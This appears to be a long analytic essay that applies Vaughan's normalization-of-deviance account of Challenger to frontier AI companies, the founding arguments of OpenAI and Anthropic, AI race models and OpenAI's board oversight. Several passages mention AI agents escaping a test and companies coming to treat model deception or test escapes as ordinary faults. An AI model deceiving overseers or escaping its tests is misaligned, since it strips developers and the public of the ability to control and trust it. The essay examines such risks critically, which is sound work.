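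Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later.

The participants looked at the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. Data from the undamaged flights was also available, but nobody charted all the flights together until after the accident. That chart showed trouble in the field joints on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

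Around 11:30 that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but not the O-rings, because Mulloy thought managers at his level had resolved the issue. The launch director, Gene Thomas, had not heard about Thiokol's objections either, and he testified that he would not have launched if he had.

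### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan first suspected the managers. She told Columbia Magazine that, from the commission's report, it looked as if "amoral, calculating managers" had acted recklessly. They seemed to fit Kagan and Scholz's model of the amoral calculator. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she realised she had made "a tremendous mistake" about halfway through a year in Oxford, while reading thousands of pages of testimony. She came to think that people who seemed to have broken NASA's rules had been following them. For example, Marshall's written definition of a launch constraint allowed a flight if managers could give a good enough reason.

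Her alternative to the amoral calculator explanation has three parts, the first of which is the culture of the booster work group. Each time the rings suffered unexpected damage, the group treated it as an increased risk, analysed it, found a cause and declared the risk acceptable. Each decision looked reasonable because it rested on the previous one. Nobody had flown a reusable spacecraft before, so engineers expected every shuttle to come back with something to repair. The damage also seemed irregular, and each case appeared to have its own local cause, such as a hole in the putty or a weak leak check.

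Vaughan's account of the engineers' thinking fits the early flights better than the last ten. She writes that they saw a mixed signal because most launches had no booster anomalies. That is true of the field joints alone but not of all the joints together, and by 1985 the signal was hardly mixed.

Vaughan treats production pressure as part of what she calls the culture of production. NASA had won approval for the shuttle in the 1970s by promising Congress a "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, so every delay cost money and damaged the agency's credibility. She argues that the schedule affected managers and engineers before they started to reason, by making it unthinkable to ground the fleet over a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. She does not think that managers weighed the schedule against the astronauts' lives. Two habits reinforced the reluctance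 to ground the fleet. Engineers trusted numbers over impressions, which is why Boisjoly's photographs of blackened grease had little effect the night before the launch. People also felt that they had done everything possible for safety once they had followed every procedure.

Nobody outside the group stepped in because of structural secrecy. Division of labour and summarizing kept information from senior officials without anyone having to conceal it. The shuttle had about 60 million parts, and senior reviewers depended on each group's own account of its parts. In February 1985 an 18-page Thiokol analysis shrank to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention cold. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told investigators that he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the backup was unreliable.

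But secrecy cannot fully explain why NASA headquarters did not act. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave officials there a detailed history of the O-ring damage. The Presidential Commission thought this history was enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the same briefing concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct, because the managers expected no disaster and broke no rules. The claim that they broke no rules is open to dispute, since the commission found that Marshall failed to report the launch constraint to the next level of management, as NASA required. But this finding gives little support to the view that the managers were amoral calculators, because failing to report a problem one considers solved is different from gambling with lives to keep a schedule.

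She accepts that amoral calculators can exist. She mentions documents in which Ford executives compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto, a car with a dangerous flaw, with a price for the expected deaths. But she notes that researchers have usually assumed such calculation without observing it. One study she cites examined 17 cases of misconduct by public organizations and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in two.

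### What managers and engineers thought the risk was

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

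Estimates of the risk differed for the main engines as well as the boosters. NASA's management put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and Marshall's own engineers at 1 in 300. Past failures supported the higher estimates. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets of all kinds, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate for a mature design slightly below 1 in 100.

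Feynman also rejected officials' reasoning about erosion. Gas had eaten a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge should carry easily. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because engineers did not design the beam to crack at all.

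Feynman did not decide whether the managers believed their own figure of 1 in 100,000 or had produced it to impress others, and the answer matters for Vaughan's argument. If they believed it, they were badly informed but not calculating, and structural secrecy would help explain how they could work beside engineers who thought the danger a thousand times greater. If they knew better and used the number to protect NASA's funding, they were closer to the managers Vaughan had first expected to find.

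### The argument about power, and a second accident

The best-known objection to Vaughan came from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies. In the book's 1999 edition, he wrote that managers used their power over engineers to launch Challenger, and that explaining the launch by culture obscures this.

The teleconference is good evidence for his view. Engineers made a recommendation, their customer's representatives attacked it, and four managers reversed it without asking the engineers again. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". By Lund's account, the burden of proof shifted under pressure in one evening, rather than through years of drift.

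Vaughan does not deny that power mattered. She said in 1998 that production pressure played a critical part in the decision, though she insisted that it worked through what people took for granted. Her later *System Effects* criticized the Presidential Commission for failing to mention managers' power over engineers. Her explanation and Perrow's also fit different periods. Perrow's fits the last night, when engineers openly opposed the launch and were overruled. It explains less about the years from 1981 to 1984, when the engineers who analysed the damage mostly agreed with their managers that it was safe to fly. Even Boisjoly, who warned in July 1985 that people could die, testified that he had been comfortable with flying at temperatures NASA had already experienced.

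On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to land. A piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and engineers had begun treating it as a maintenance matter. At a press conference a few days later, the program's manager held up a similar piece and said, "We were comfortable with it." As Vaughan recounts, the official Columbia inquiry compared its findings with hers and found few differences. It described the same acceptance of anomalies, pressure to keep flying, and reliance by senior reviewers on what project groups told them.

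After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible for the decision to launch. If bad managers had been the cause, this should have helped more than it did. NASA also created a new safety office, but without the direct authority the commission had asked for, and local safety staff were still funded by the programs they checked. This is good evidence that the cause lay in the organization. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan over Perrow, because tight budgets and managers' authority over engineers also persisted. The Columbia inquiry was not an independent test of Vaughan's theory either, since she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer. In *NASA Revisited*, she examines that experience as a case of how sociologists negotiate the meaning of their work outside universities.

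### Applying the theory to AI companies

Researchers have since looked for normalization of deviance outside NASA. In 2023 Nejc Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, report that the review found consistent evidence of the pattern in all five industries. But the review covered studies that had already applied the concept, so it shows that the pattern can occur in many places but doesn't measure how often it occurs or ends in an accident.

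In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They look for each mechanism in frontier AI companies.

- **Production pressure.** Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. Safety tests can delay a release, so the people who ask for caution have to make the case for it.
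- **False assurance from past success.** When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, developers take this as support for both the model and the tests, and it becomes harder to argue for stricter ones.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives, so a warning may not reach the people who decide on a release.
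- **Erosion of independent oversight.** AI companies write their own safety policies, run many of their own tests and judge the results. At Boeing, employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the government regulator.

The evidence for production pressure and weak oversight is fairly clear because the companies' competition and self-written policies are public. The other two mechanisms concern what people inside the companies know and infer, and for these the paper relies mostly on general literature and public statements by researchers who resigned. The paper's most concrete example of a warning sign is OpenAI's report on how its agents escaped from a test in July 2026.

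*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also uses Challenger to criticize AI developers. It argues that a model's good test scores are little evidence that the whole system of people and machines around it is safe. Yet it rejects talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction from how real systems fail. One can therefore agree that these tests give false assurance without accepting the leaders' warnings of catastrophe.

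Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence in their comparison is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. Researchers might resign and companies might rewrite their policies because standards are slipping, or because an organization is learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the timing of policy changes could help distinguish these explanations. A harder problem is that the full record of normalization becomes available only after a disaster. Vaughan had more than 200,000 documents from NASA and Thiokol because a commission collected them after seven people died, and nobody has a comparable collection for an AI company.

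Barkett and colleagues also observe that AI has no mature standards, so whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be dangerous, but it means AI companies have no earlier expectation to drift away from, whereas NASA and Thiokol had one for the O-rings.

### What could become normal when the danger is stated openly

NASA's managers believed the launch was safe, whereas AI leaders say that what they are building may not be safe. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI are far more aware of the risks than NASA was, but argue that awareness does not prevent normalization while the organization stays the same. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Awareness also conflicts with Vaughan's explanation, in which people carry on because they do not see the danger. Several NASA officials testified that they would have objected to the launch had they known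 more, which is plausible, though they said it with hindsight. The heads of AI companies already know of the general danger, and some of the warnings come from them, whereas at NASA optimism was greatest at the top.

Yet in 1982 NASA wrote in its list of critical parts that a leak in the joint would destroy the shuttle and its crew, and the shuttle flew 19 more times before Challenger's last launch. The engineers who put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 still went to work. NASA came to treat damage to the rings as normal, even though it was evidence that the danger was getting closer. People can agree that a failure would be catastrophic and still stop being alarmed by signs of one.

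Something similar could happen in an AI company. Its chief executive may say that some future system could escape human control, while its staff judge the present model safe enough to release. The staff's judgment could drift over time. A company might at first call deception or an escape from a test a reason to stop, but after several such incidents without serious harm, treat them as ordinary faults to fix before the next release. It might also start to demand less evidence of safety, or ask its safety staff to prove danger, as happened to Thiokol's engineers. Either change would be normalization in Vaughan's sense if the company had set the original standard itself.

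A leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is different because it is a forecast, not a limit that anyone promised to respect. People may get used to hearing "10%", but they break no rule by carrying on. Better reporting inside the company would not stop a leader who already accepts that number. Normalization also requires an organization with a history of flights or releases, so it cannot explain why people who feared AI founded companies to build it.

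## "Better us than them" in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic used the "better us than them" argument to justify building the technology they feared. They wrote the argument down as they went along, so readers can check whom they feared at each stage and whether their later decisions followed from it.

### Google as the rival

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of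 messages released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman or published by OpenAI.

Altman made this argument in a private email more than six months before OpenAI's launch that December, so he did not invent it afterwards to defend the company. But he was also asking Musk, a very rich man, for help, and appealing to Musk's well-known fear of AI was a good way to get it. The email therefore cannot show that the argument was Altman's main motive.

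Safety was prominent in the early plans, at least on paper. In June 2015 Altman called safety "a first-class requirement" and proposed that a foundation own the technology, with five people deciding how to use it in unclear cases. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

The founders mainly feared that Google would concentrate power. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Nobody explains in the released emails what DeepMind had done to earn this description. In April he wrote that the point of creating OpenAI was to keep AI's power widely distributed.

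At first the founders also promised to share their research openly. Within weeks of the launch, an acquaintance of Musk's warned that this was dangerous and "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup".

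In 2017, less than two years after OpenAI's launch, its founders came to distrust one another. They wanted a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, doubted that their own group was a safe choice to build AGI. On September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that one of OpenAI's goals was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They asked Altman whether AGI was his primary motivation, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been one of the motives behind their own decisions.

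China first appears as a rival in the released emails in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news story about Beijing's AI plans. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to government project. The exchange took place 19 months after OpenAI launched, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that nobody cited China at the start.

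By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman agreed it had to change course, but said it was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, said that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy each advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk left OpenAI's board the next month.

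### A promise to help a competitor

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In a March 2019 draft announcement of its for-profit arm, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if its investors received nothing.

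People who cared more about careful development than about winning would make this kind of promise. But in the same Charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge" of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI would also decide for itself which rivals counted as value-aligned.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, omits the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported at the time. OpenAI did not formally withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in June. The new principles contain a weaker statement, that Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promises to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't explain why he left out the earlier promise.

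Three months earlier, Amodei had written that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one to two years away, and his company presents itself as the kind of safety-conscious project the Charter describes. So the promise disappeared as its trigger was getting closer, which is what decoupling predicts. A possible innocent explanation is that OpenAI had concluded that no rival was both careful enough and far enough ahead.

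### From OpenAI to China

Amodei was a senior research leader at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders have said they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, so OpenAI was the developer they hoped to improve on. But Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the fullest early statement of the company's strategy, names no rival. It warns that competition could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems.

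The essay's main argument is that safety research requires access to the most advanced models. Anthropic expected many of the most serious dangers to appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by following written principles. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that convincing evidence of this would come only from using them. This argument is more modest than Altman's in 2015, because he wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, while Anthropic needed only to stay close enough to the front to study the latest systems.

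Anthropic acknowledged that safety research on large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, repeated this in almost the same words in a statement to the US Senate. The company said it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only once other companies' public models had come closer to it in capability.

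By January 2026 the main rival was China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked those he most feared would use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, and then undemocratic countries with large data centers. AI companies themselves came last, which he found "somewhat awkward" to say. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

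His alternative was to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* extended the plan to a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and withhold them from adversaries. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also wrote that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

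### The argument in numbers

In December 2025 a forum user called kouteiheika quoted a passage in Anthropic's voice that calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the passage says, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. Without the names of particular rivals, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
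2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on who leads.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
4. If we join, we have a real chance of leading.
5. Our joining removes more danger than it adds by speeding up the race.
6. Therefore we should join.

In his May 2015 email, Altman states the first premise and implies the third. In the released founding emails, nobody tries to estimate how much danger a new competitor would add, although the whole argument depends on it.

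A little algebra shows why. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if a reckless company leads and c the risk if the careful one leads. Let q be the chance that joining puts the careful company in the lead, and d the risk that its joining adds by speeding up the race. If the careful company stays out, the risk is r. If it joins, the risk is qc + (1 − q)r + d. Joining therefore makes the world safer only if

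q(r − c) > d.

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 30%, c is 20% and q is 0.3. The gain from joining is 0.3 × (30 − 20), or 3 percentage points. If the faster race adds 2 points of risk, joining lowers the total from 30% to 29%. If it adds 4 points, joining raises the total to 31%. Nobody can measure any of these quantities to within a point or two, so two sincere people could easily reach opposite conclusions.

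The formula also implies that a careful company achieves little if it has little chance of leading. In February 2018 Musk thought that OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, even with Tesla's money. By December he put its chance of being relevant, without dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." On those odds, the argument gave OpenAI no reason to continue as it was. It could either find far more money, which it did, or stop.

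### What racing does to careful developers

The formula treats c as fixed, as if a careful company would stay equally careful under pressure. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model in which carefulness depends on the race. A first version appeared as a technical report in October 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's safe victory depends on enmity, e, which also runs from 0 to 1. At zero enmity,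 a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains when it restates the model.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level below s − D. It will do so only if that is still better for it than letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore D/e, or full safety if D is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

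With more teams, the average gap between the best two is smaller, which leaves less room for safety. If the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance from 67% to 42%. Surprisingly, if neither of two fierce rivals knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50%, lower than when both teams know both capabilities. Teams that know they are nearly tied can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race, while teams without that knowledge gain less from each cut. The percentages show the direction of each effect and are not forecasts.

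Every team in this model wants a safe outcome, but the winner still cuts corners on safety. According to this model, OpenAI's founders made the race more dangerous just by adding a team. Their view of DeepMind made it worse, because a team that believes its rival will become a dictator has very high enmity. Brockman's remark that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies was an argument for low enmity. The founders also watched their rivals closely. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that one of Google's AI groups had about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, when OpenAI had 600.

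The model also undermines Amodei's argument that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast". If that is true, the careful company has only a small lead, which adds little safety. His plan to restrict China's chips makes more sense under the model, because it is meant to widen the gap.

The model allows only one winner and one decision, and it leaves out companies whose safety research helps everyone. Later models spread the race over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, safe development is slower and more expensive, and a company that cuts corners bears the penalty itself.

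In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game of this kind in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a personal setback if that player won or tied the race. This chance could rise to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held, and players chose the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%.

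Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when the other player had made one in the round before. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, so other researchers need to confirm them. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game cannot show how people behave when they endanger everyone. But it does suggest that a careful person in a race may stop being careful once a rival does.

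### Whether AI was coming anyway

Even in 2015, there was a fairly good case that powerful AI was inevitable. Google had the money, the researchers and the computers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AGI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Amodei adds that powerful AI takes little more than the right combination of data and computing power.

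But AI could be "coming anyway" and still be delayed. In his email, Altman asked whether anyone could stop AI, not whether anyone could delay it. A ten-year delay would have been valuable to people who thought nobody yet knew how to make AI safe. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that AI was out of reach because researchers lacked key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". If so, what a few dozen top people chose to work on mattered a great deal, and OpenAI was recruiting them to work on AGI. Each company that joins because it believes AI is inevitable also gives the next one more reason to believe it, which helps make the belief true.

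Amodei's version of the argument depends on China. He argues that nobody could persuade authoritarian governments to stop, because the technology is too valuable and there is no way to enforce a halt. But he calls chips and chip-making tools the single greatest bottleneck, and says China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. The few countries that control this bottleneck could use it to enforce a halt at least partly. A reader commenting on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay, asks whether stronger evidence of danger might change China's mind. Amodei accepts something similar for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive terrorist attacks. He is very confident about how governments will behave, although he warns in the same essay against confident predictions of how AI will behave. By September he had partly moved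 away from this position and was calling for a slowdown.

Another question is why China should be "them". *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that an autocratic government threatens mainly its own people, as Amodei concedes, and that what matters is whether a country is aggressive towards others. This is a fair criticism of an argument that starts from China's system of government. It does not fully answer Amodei, who also fears that AI could give any leading country an advantage that no other could overcome. But that fear applies to the United States too, and he does list democracies as his second-greatest worry.

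The premise is strongest as the narrow claim that no single company could have prevented powerful AI by staying out of the field. That was probably true in 2015 and certainly true by 2023. But a company's decision to enter could still have affected how soon powerful AI arrived.

### Who counts as careful

Altman wanted OpenAI to be a safer developer than Google, and Amodei and his colleagues wanted Anthropic to be safer than OpenAI. Hassabis has also warned about AI for years. Each may sincerely believe that his own company is more careful than the others, but they cannot all be right.

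The formula shows what goes wrong when several companies reason this way. Suppose three companies each expect that joining will lower the risk by 3 points and raise it by 2, so all three join. If only one of them is really more careful than the existing leader, they lower the risk by 3 points in total but raise it by 6. The risk goes from 30% to 33%, although each company calculated correctly from its own assumptions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a related point about the "unilateralist's curse". Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and if any of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

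Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was more careful in its early years. Holding Claude back in 2022 was a real sacrifice, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention with a kind of product Anthropic already had. A participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* argued in 2023 that startups usually build the best system they can and rush it to market, and that Anthropic deserved credit for resisting. The participant was unsure whether building such systems was good for the world at all.

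It is harder to establish whether a careful company will stay careful. Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the *Core views* essay, complains that the essay says nothing about incentives. The founders, funders and employees would all gain enormously from going faster, and Matuschak thinks any claim that they will resist needs a long justification. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a more specific charge, that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The reported impressions were not written promises, and people may remember the conversations differently.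 Still, Anthropic held back its first model in 2022 and was competing for the lead a few years later.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI is such a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, that civilization struggles to restrain it at all. He called this "the trap". Quartz observed that he was helping to lead the gold rush he described.

### Whether the new companies sped up the race

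OpenAI intensified the competition for researchers before it publicly launched. On December 11, 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's whole team, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By 2017, OpenAI was also competing for computing power. Sutskever wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He said it needed to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then increase its spending exponentially.

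*Core views* says that several of the people who later founded Anthropic worked out the scaling laws in 2019, which showed that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's breakthrough language model. This work gave every competitor a reason to spend more. Google announced a rival chatbot less than three months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

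Karpathy, however, thought in 2018 that progress came mainly from larger computers and that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. If he was right, Google would eventually have built powerful AI even without OpenAI, though nobody can know how much later. But OpenAI bid up salaries, demonstrated that scale works and released a product that its larger rivals rushed to match, so it probably brought powerful AI closer. The evidence that OpenAI's founding sped up the race is better than the evidence that it made the leading developer safer. Anthropic's effect is less clear, because the race was already under way by 2021 and one more company probably changed its pace less.

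### What the defenders say

Defenders of the strategy reply that a careful company does good even if it never leads. Its research and influence remove some amount of risk, b, whoever wins, so joining helps if q(r − c) + b exceeds d. In the example where a faster race added 4 points of risk, a b of 1.5 points would be enough to justify joining. This is Anthropic's best reply, and the dispute is then over how large b is.

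Anthropic itself has stressed safety research most. The company publishes work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on training models to follow principles. Any developer can use the results, but Matuschak asks why other companies would take notice of them, and the *Core views* essay doesn't say. Safety work can also improve a product, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its safety methods are economically valuable. This gives rivals a reason to copy them but also makes the race more profitable.

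A company at the frontier may also have more influence on policy. In June 2026, Amodei proposed binding rules that would require outside testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The rules would let the government block models that failed. He added that Anthropic's peers had "come around to the same positions" it had held for years. Five months earlier, he had written that American policymakers had largely rejected even Anthropic's common-sense proposals. Speaking out has not hurt Anthropic financially, either. Amodei says that some people told him its criticism of government policy would bring unfavorable treatment, but that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it was making those criticisms.

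The third reply is that a careful company sets standards that its rivals copy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". His best example is a set of filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons. The filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Some other companies have adopted filters too, but others have not, and Amodei worries that companies will remove them to save money. He concludes that voluntary action by Anthropic or any other single company cannot solve the problem, so his example supports regulation more than it supports relying on companies to copy each other.

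### Cause or excuse

Altman and Musk discussed the argument before they founded OpenAI, so it could have been a cause of their decision to build. A harder test is whether conduct changes when the argument's premises do. So far the rival has changed from Google to OpenAI to China, while the conclusion has always been to keep building. OpenAI now uses the national version too. When it published some of Musk's old emails in December 2024, it wrote that it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. Each rival may have been a reasonable choice at the time, but an argument that leads to the same conclusion whoever the rival is would also be a convenient excuse.

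A company that acted on the argument would say in advance what would make it stop. OpenAI came closest in its Charter, which named a trigger. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, its role would be to sound the alarm and perhaps help halt AI progress in the meantime, but it did not say what evidence would be enough. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind, arguing in part that less careful rivals would carry on.

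Outsiders could use the race model to test whether a company means what it says. In the model, a careful developer with a larger lead can take more precautions, so a sincere company should spend longer on testing when it is well ahead and hurry only when rivals are close. If export controls gave American companies the buffer that Amodei wants, releases should slow down. If they came just as fast, fear of China would not have been the reason for the pace. Anthropic passed this test in 2022, when it was ahead of the public competition and held back Claude. Doing the same now, with far more revenue to lose, would be stronger evidence.

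A company that wants careful people to build AI should be content to let an equally careful rival do it, so the clearest evidence of that motive would be giving up its place to one. If it mainly wants to build AI itself, it can always find a reason why its rivals are not careful enough. Rotblat left Los Alamos when his reason for being there had gone, but no frontier AI company has yet said that a competitor is safe enough to make its own work unnecessary.

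## OpenAI's board and safety staff, 2022–2024

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, a safeguard few technology companies have. The directors could dismiss the chief executive if they thought the company was straying from its mission of benefiting humanity. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the organization had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back within five days. The board could stop something dangerous only if it knew about the danger and its power worked in practice. Much of the evidence on both points comes from Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In that lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves.

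### What the directors did not know

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that McCauley and Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner testified that she was not surprised because she was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account matches the others.

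Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been talking for months about building a chat product. He conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release. His explanation is plausible, because a preview of an existing model may not have looked like a decision for the board. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Toner thought the episode showed that OpenAI had no adequate process for decisions that could affect its mission.

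OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review, according to Futurism. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without the review. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because Sutskever, who included the episode in a memo to the independent directors, later said under oath that he had relied on what Murati told him and did not know whether the model had been reviewed.

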